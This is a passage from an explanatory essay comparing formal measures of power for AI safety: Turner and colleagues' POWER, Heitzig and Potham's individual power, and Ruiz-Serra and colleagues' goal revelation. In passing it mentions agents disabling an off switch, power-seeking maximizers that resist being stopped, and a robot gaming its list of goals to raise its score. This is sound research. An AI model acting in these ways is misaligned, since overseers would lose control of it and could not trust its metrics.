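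If the opposite goal turns out to be the right one, and people want the crate in the corner, an agent that has kept it out can still push it in and so loses almost nothing, whereas an agent that has already pushed it in can't undo this if people want it out. If the two goals were equally likely, the mean reward would be zero in every state, so mean reward alone would give no reason to prefer either agent. The penalized agent would still be ahead by an average of 235 in the first grid and 237.5 in the second, because the average over goals includes the value of keeping the choice open until the goal is known.

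The random goals give weaker support. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 250, so the mean leads are about 6 percent and 0.5 percent of the range. Turner and colleagues don't know why the second grid differs. It may be because the pacing person changes the state at every step. While the person is there, the agent can't stay in a single high-reward state and has to cycle through several states, which usually earns less under uniform IID reward. Bumping into the person removes them, so it might reduce the agent's reward only slightly, or even increase it. If so, the score correctly measures average ability over random goals, but that average doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone gets hurt.

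The experiment also can't show that the average is better than the absolute penalty. When Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value, so that the penalty followed changes in the average, the agent behaved identically in both grids and got the same scores. The off-switch grid from 2019 would have been a better test of the difference, since disabling the switch raises the agent's ability to achieve almost every goal. But the 2022 experiment corrected every agent at step 10, regardless of what it had done.

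## Alternatives to taking the average

A mean measures how well an agent can expect to do from a position, but not how many goals the position is good for. Suppose a traveler at a crossroads can go straight to *fork*, which leads to *beach* and *cabin*, or to an inn. At the inn, the traveler can stay for good or go on to *fork*. With uniform IID reward and in the limit as γ approaches 1, POWER is 3/4 at the inn, which offers a choice of three places to stay, and 2/3 at *fork*, which offers two. The traveler therefore seeks more POWER by going to the inn than by going straight to *fork*.

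Going to the inn is nevertheless the best move for only a third of reward functions. If the inn has the highest reward of the three places, a very patient traveler goes there and stays. If the beach or the cabin has the highest reward, the traveler should go straight to *fork*, because stopping at the inn would replace a step in the best place with a step in a worse one. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so going straight to *fork* is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. In an appendix to the 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues use an example with the same four numbers to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

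The mean and the count give different answers because a permanent gain for a third of the goals outweighs a one-time loss for the rest. When the inn is the best place, it is better than the next best by 1/4 on average, and the traveler gains that amount at every later step. When it isn't, the traveler loses 3/8 on average by stopping there, but only once.

Someone who has to choose a road before learning the goal should use the mean, like a taxi driver deciding where to wait. To predict which road a traveler with an unknown goal will take, we should instead use the share of goals for which each road is best. Multiplying one goal's rewards by ten doesn't change this share, so we don't have to decide how to scale goals against each other.

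But we can't always rank positions by counting goals. Suppose a person is equally likely to become a surfer, a skier or a painter, and values three houses as follows:

| Goal | House A | House B | House C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Skiing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Painting | 2 | 1 | 3 |

House A is better than B for two of the three goals, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two, so counting the goals for which one house is better than another doesn't produce a consistent ranking. All three houses tie on the average, with a mean of 2 each.

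### A machine that is good at one thing

The commenter who brought up the superhuman paperclip maker was questioning the average itself, which makes any specialist look weak.

In his reply, Harris pointed out that machines built to make thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils would first gather the same computing hardware, which is why having it counts as high POWER. Each would then use up its options to make its own product. He compared this to a male praying mantis, which gives its life to mate, and concluded that a pure maximizer should end with zero POWER. He also suggested testing this by following an agent along its path to see whether its POWER first rises and then falls.

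We can run a small version of this test with numbers we already have. With uniform IID reward and γ = 0.9, POWER rises from 0.725 in *queue* to 0.75 at *desk*, then falls to 0.5 when the agent enters the terminal state it prefers most. This is the pattern Harris predicted, except that POWER ends at 0.5, the lowest possible value under this distribution, instead of zero.

Averaging over goals gives a low score to a machine that can do only one thing with its hardware. We could instead score each agent on its best goal, but then a rock would get the highest possible score, because it can achieve the goal of lying still. To exclude the rock, we would have to count only goals that are hard to achieve, and specify for whom they are hard.

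We probably call the paperclip machine powerful because it could get its way even if everyone else tried to stop it. The natural way to measure that is by how much other people's attainable utility falls when the machine is around, rather than by how well the machine would do at making thumbtacks.

### Goal-attainment capability

Heitzig and Potham, who want an AI system (the robot) to protect people's power, combine goals by a different rule. In the 2026 version of their work, they treat a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which a person owns a house. The person's **goal-attainment capability** for that goal, written C, is

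- 1 if the present state belongs to the goal,
- 0 if the present state is terminal and doesn't belong to it, and
- γ_h times the expected capability at the next step in all other cases.

C is therefore the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it. If they would reach it in exactly three steps with probability 1/2, and otherwise never, C is γ_h³/2. Only the first arrival counts, so with γ_h = 0.9, a person at *home* has a capability of 0.9 for the goal of being in *shop*, even though they can't stay there. The corresponding one-state reward function contributed only 0.53 to POWER, because it rewarded each visit.

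**Individual power** combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum has one term for each goal, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power, so 2^I is the effective number of goals open to them.

Heitzig and Potham also require that every state belong to at least one goal, a condition they call coverage. In the candy example, the simplest list that meets it has one goal for each of the five states. With γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, it gives:

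| Goal | From *start* | From *wait* | From *candy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in *start* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in *wait* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Be in *candy* | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Be in *chocolate* | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Be in *hug* | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 3.93 | 2.62 | 1 |
| Individual power (bits) | 1.98 | 1.39 | 0 |

The order is the same as under POWER with equally likely one-state goals, but the terminal state now scores zero, so by this measure a maximizer that has used up all its options ends with no power.

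### What the conditions force

Heitzig and Potham start from conditions that a measure of power should meet and prove how much of each formula follows from those conditions.

The capability C must meet six conditions. It may depend only on the probabilities of what happens when the person pursues the goal. It is zero exactly when the goal has no chance of success. It is 1 when the goal already holds and less than 1 otherwise, because a goal can lose its relevance while the person is still working toward it. Until the goal holds, C depends only on what the capability might be at the next step, and it rises continuously with those possible values. The last condition is the independence condition from expected utility theory, which says that if two prospects have a part in common, that part doesn't affect which of them is better.

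These six conditions still allow many formulas. For example, we could average the square roots of the next capabilities, square the result and multiply by γ_h. If a coin toss at the next step decides whether the person attains the goal, their capability would then be γ_h/4 instead of γ_h/2. Heitzig and Potham choose the plain expectation because it is the simplest option, and they write that choosing it for this reason seems more honest than adding conditions to force it.

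The conditions on I determine more of the formula:

| What the measure must do | What this forces |
|---|---|
| Depend only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to; rise continuously with each capability; ignore goals with equal capability in both states when it compares them | An increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
| Stay the same when we add an unreachable goal | A term of zero for unreachable goals, and one formula for lists of any length |
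| Rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one | Terms that grow faster than in proportion to C |
| Keep the same ranking when we multiply all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay does | Terms proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Add up across situations that don't affect each other | The logarithm |

The condition about delay allows only terms that are positive powers, negative powers or logarithms of C. Negative powers and logarithms are infinite or undefined when C is zero, as it is for unreachable goals, so only positive powers remain. The logarithm outside these terms comes from the way goals combine. Someone who can attain any of four goals at work and any of eight at home can attain any of 32 pairs, and taking base-2 logarithms turns 4 × 8 = 32 into 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

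However, the argument has gaps. Because of coverage, each state already fulfills some goal and has a capability of 1 for it. If we multiply all of a state's capabilities by 0.9, we get a list without a 1, which no state can have. So the condition about delay, read strictly, never applies. It forces the terms to be C^ζ only if we also accept it for lists of capabilities that can't occur, as the proof does.

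The proof for the logarithm assumes that the capability for two independent goals together is the product of the separate capabilities. This fails when γ_h is below 1. Suppose a person can turn on a lamp with one hand and a heater with the other, both with certainty and in the same step. The capability is γ_h for each goal and also γ_h for both together, but the product is γ_h². Without discounting, the assumption holds if goals stay fulfilled once the person attains them.

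This second gap matters little, because taking the logarithm doesn't change how the measure ranks states. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham call this choice "somewhat arbitrary", since they transform the scores again when they combine the power of different people.

### Two certain outcomes or four uncertain ones

The exponent ζ is what separates this measure most clearly from a mean. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, so that each outcome has a probability of 1/2 if the person tries for it. We can leave out discounting and the goal that the starting state already fulfills. The capabilities then add up to 2 for both people, but their power differs:

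| | Two certain outcomes | Four outcomes at probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average capability over four goals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average best reward, uniform IID | 0.667 | 0.617 |

With ζ = 2, the two certain outcomes contribute 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit. The four uncertain ones contribute 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. In general, the person with the coin tosses has 2 − ζ bits.

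The last row shows that a mean can also favor certainty. Under uniform IID reward, a coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their rewards, which is rarely very high. But when each goal is to reach a single outcome, a toss with a half chance of success is worth exactly half as much as certain success, so the mean favors neither the toss nor certainty.

Preferring reliability sometimes lowers the average chance of success. Suppose one person can try for any of four outcomes with a 60 percent chance of success, and another can achieve only two of the four, but with certainty. With ζ = 2, the first person has about 0.53 bits, less than the second. Yet if each were assigned one of the four outcomes at random as a goal, the first would succeed 60 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. The measure I would be higher for the first person only if their chance of success exceeded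 71 percent. An assistant waiting to learn which of the four goals to pursue would therefore do worse if it relied on the measure I instead of the mean.

Heitzig and Potham chose a ζ above 1 to give the robot a reason to reduce uncertainty. This is a decision about what the robot should do, and a sensible one for a machine that affects people's plans. A person who only wanted the best chance of success would have no reason to share this preference for less uncertainty.

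Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is symmetry. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into k goals. If a person can bring about any of them, the score is log₂ k bits. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, the score is 0. If all k goals are equally likely whatever the person does, the score is (1−ζ) log₂ k. They suggest viewing this last case as one where nature is all-powerful and the person is powerless, so the score should be −log₂ k, as far below zero as full control is above it. This requires ζ = 2.

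The argument is neat but not very persuasive. With four outcomes, someone whose outcome is decided by a fair lottery would score −2 bits and someone whose outcome is fixed would score 0, although neither can change anything. Coverage also rules out negative scores, because the goal that the present state fulfills always contributes 1 to the sum. The symmetry therefore appears only in a setting that the main definition excludes. Heitzig and Potham also mention that ζ = 2 gives simple formulas and a link to collision entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

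Adding unreachable goals also lowers a mean but not individual power. If a person can attain both goals on a list of two, their average capability is 1 and their individual power is 1 bit. Adding two goals they can't attain lowers the average to 0.5 but leaves individual power at 1 bit. This is useful when we compare scores from lists of different lengths. It doesn't affect how two states rank on the same list, because an equally weighted mean is the sum divided by the number of goals, and dividing every state's score by the same number doesn't change their order.

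### People who make mistakes

Like the version of POWER for agents with limited skill, C depends on a model of what the person would do, so it can be low for someone who has good options but can't find them.

Heitzig and Potham describe such a model in the 2025 version. With some probability, the person follows a habit, which may reflect social norms. Otherwise the person compares the options and chooses each with probability proportional to e^(β × value). At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. β can differ from state to state, for example because the person is tired. A robot that tries to raise the person's power therefore has a reason to create situations in which the person thinks more clearly.

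In the model, the person chooses based on their own expectations about the robot and other people. The robot then calculates how often those choices would succeed, using its own best estimate of how everyone will behave. If someone wrongly believes that no one will answer the door, they won't knock, so their capability for getting in is low even though someone would have answered.

One consequence is that a longer menu can reduce power. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot decides how many options to offer, and each option attains a different goal. With k options, the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). Power is highest at about

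k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Sum of capabilities | Individual power (bits), ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 2.25 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 10.02 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 16.87 | 1.51 |

Heitzig and Potham attribute the limit to the person's mistakes. But the third column keeps rising, so with ζ = 1 the robot would offer as many options as it could, however confused the person became. A shorter menu is better only if we combine the mistakes with a preference for reliability. It's doubtful that 19 is the right limit, since a diner who picks the wrong dish nearly half the time might prefer a much shorter menu.

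### The list of goals as a prior

Individual power needs no probability distribution over goals, and Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as goal-agnostic. The robot doesn't try to guess what anyone wants, but somebody has to list the goals, and each one counts equally.

Suppose a person on the coast can reach only the beach and a person in the hills can reach only the cabin. If the list has one goal for each place, both people have 0 bits. If it has ten goals for ten stretches of the same beach, and the person on the coast can attain any of them, that person has 3.3 bits. Keeping a single beach goal and giving it ten times the weight would produce the same sums.

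Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if the N goals on the list are equally likely, 2^I/N is the average of C^ζ. So the measure still takes an average, after raising each capability to the power ζ. The conditions still leave a prior over goals, because they require equal weights and don't determine which goals are on the list.

Since C lies between 0 and 1, no goal can contribute more than 1 to the sum, so multiplying a goal's rewards can't make it dominate, as it can with POWER. The only way to give a goal more weight is to list more versions of it. For example, the paperclip machine has 0 bits if the list has a single goal about paperclips and the machine can attain no others, but about 20 bits if the list has a separate goal for each exact number of paperclips from one to a million, all attainable with certainty.

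Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variants than others, or if some are much broader. They suggest deriving the list from the model of the world. If the possible histories form a tree, so that no two paths ever meet, every state can be its own goal. The sum then has a convenient recursive form:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ · Σ p(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

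The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ when they try to. In the candy example, each terminal state scores 1, *wait* scores 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, and *start* scores 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 2.62) = 3.93, as in the table.

This removes the separate list but makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world into states. The prisoner with the two useless buttons has 0 bits if the cell is one state. If the model records the first ten presses, the prisoner can reach 2,047 states, including the present one, and has nearly 11 bits without discounting. Heitzig and Potham had rejected single states as goals in the 2025 version for a similar reason, saying that such goals would not behave well when the model is refined.

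In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham suggest bringing back an explicit prior: a robot could learn about people's actual goals and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by its current beliefs. A robot that learned slowly would mostly keep options open, while one that learned quickly would behave more like an ordinary assistant.

The list of goals becomes a bigger problem if the system that is optimizing for a high score can influence it. Listing every goal twice, with a trivial difference, adds exactly 1 bit to the score without helping anyone. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in choosing the possible goals could lead to "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion manuscript studies how a robot could game the choice of goals and proposes a design change to prevent it. That manuscript doesn't seem to be public as of early December 2026.

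### What behavior reveals about goals

We could also try to measure power without asking whether people succeed. If people with different goals bring about different results, they seem to have some influence over what happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure this influence by **goal revelation**, the average number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching the states the person passes through.

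Individual power guarantees a minimum of goal revelation. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no path can fulfill two of them. The observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal the path fulfilled. This guess is right at least as often as the average capability, which is at least 2^I/N. Let e be the highest error rate that this allows, 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. As long as I is at least zero, goal revelation is at least

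log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N−1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. The term h(e) covers whether the guess is right, and the last term covers which of the other goals it was if the guess is wrong.

For example, suppose a remote control has one button for the lamp and one for the heater. Each works 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. With ζ = 1, the minimum is 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. The actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns the goal whenever the remote works and learns nothing when it fails. With ζ = 2, the minimum falls to about 0.30 bits, although the remote is the same.

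Suppose the wires are swapped, so that the lamp button controls the heater and the heater button controls the lamp. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, because they can infer from the heater coming on that the person wanted the lamp. But the person never gets what they want, so both capabilities are zero. In this setting, which drops coverage, individual power is minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of goals if the rewiring gives every goal the result of a different one.

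The proof assumes the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Most people would notice the swap after a few tries and press the other button, which would restore their capabilities. The result matters more when the system is too complicated for people to work out what went wrong, or when they make the choice only once.

Empowerment, the older measure of how much information a person's actions could carry about later states, has a different weakness. It takes no account of what anyone might want, so it can rate useless options above useful ones. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps. One interface lets them flip any of seven switches unrelated to the goals, or do nothing, at each step. That gives eight possibilities per step and 9 bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. Another interface lets them attain any of the four goals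 at any step. There are 13 possible histories, one for each combination of goal and step and one in which the person does nothing, so empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each to compare the measures in less contrived cases. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The researchers drew the probabilities for each action uniformly from all possible sets of five probabilities. The person always chose the action most likely to bring about their goal, and ζ was 1.

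The states averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The minimum calculated from individual power averaged 0.274 bits. An observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so seeing the behavior removed only about a fifth of it. Most of the remaining uncertainty was due to chance in the outcomes. In a third of the states, two or more goals also had the same best action, so the observer couldn't tell them apart.

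| | Empowerment and goal revelation | Goal revelation and the minimum from individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states in the same order | 88% | 81% |
| Environments where both pick the same best state | 57.8% | 41.8% |

The two measures' agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they describe it as close to a coin flip, because two measures choosing at random among 50 states would agree only 2 percent of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, they were usually close. The state with the highest minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

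As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, these environments make agreement likely because they contain no useless switches or crossed wires. Agreement was lower with more outcomes and actions. With ζ = 1, individual power ranks states exactly as the average capability does, so the simulation compares an ordinary mean with two measures of information and doesn't test the preference for reliability.

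Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a second minimum for goal revelation in real systems, which allows goals to overlap. One can estimate it from records of use, using only how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a session fulfills on average, intended or not. Suppose users succeed 80 percent of the time and an average session fulfills two of ten possible goals. A session would then fulfill a randomly chosen goal 20 percent of the time, and the difference between the two rates implies at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation.

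But the formula would also guarantee 0.32 bits if users never got what they wanted while sessions still fulfilled two of the ten goals, because consistent failure is informative too. Anyone using the formula to check whether people are losing power would also have to look at the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the formula only for monitoring, since rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.
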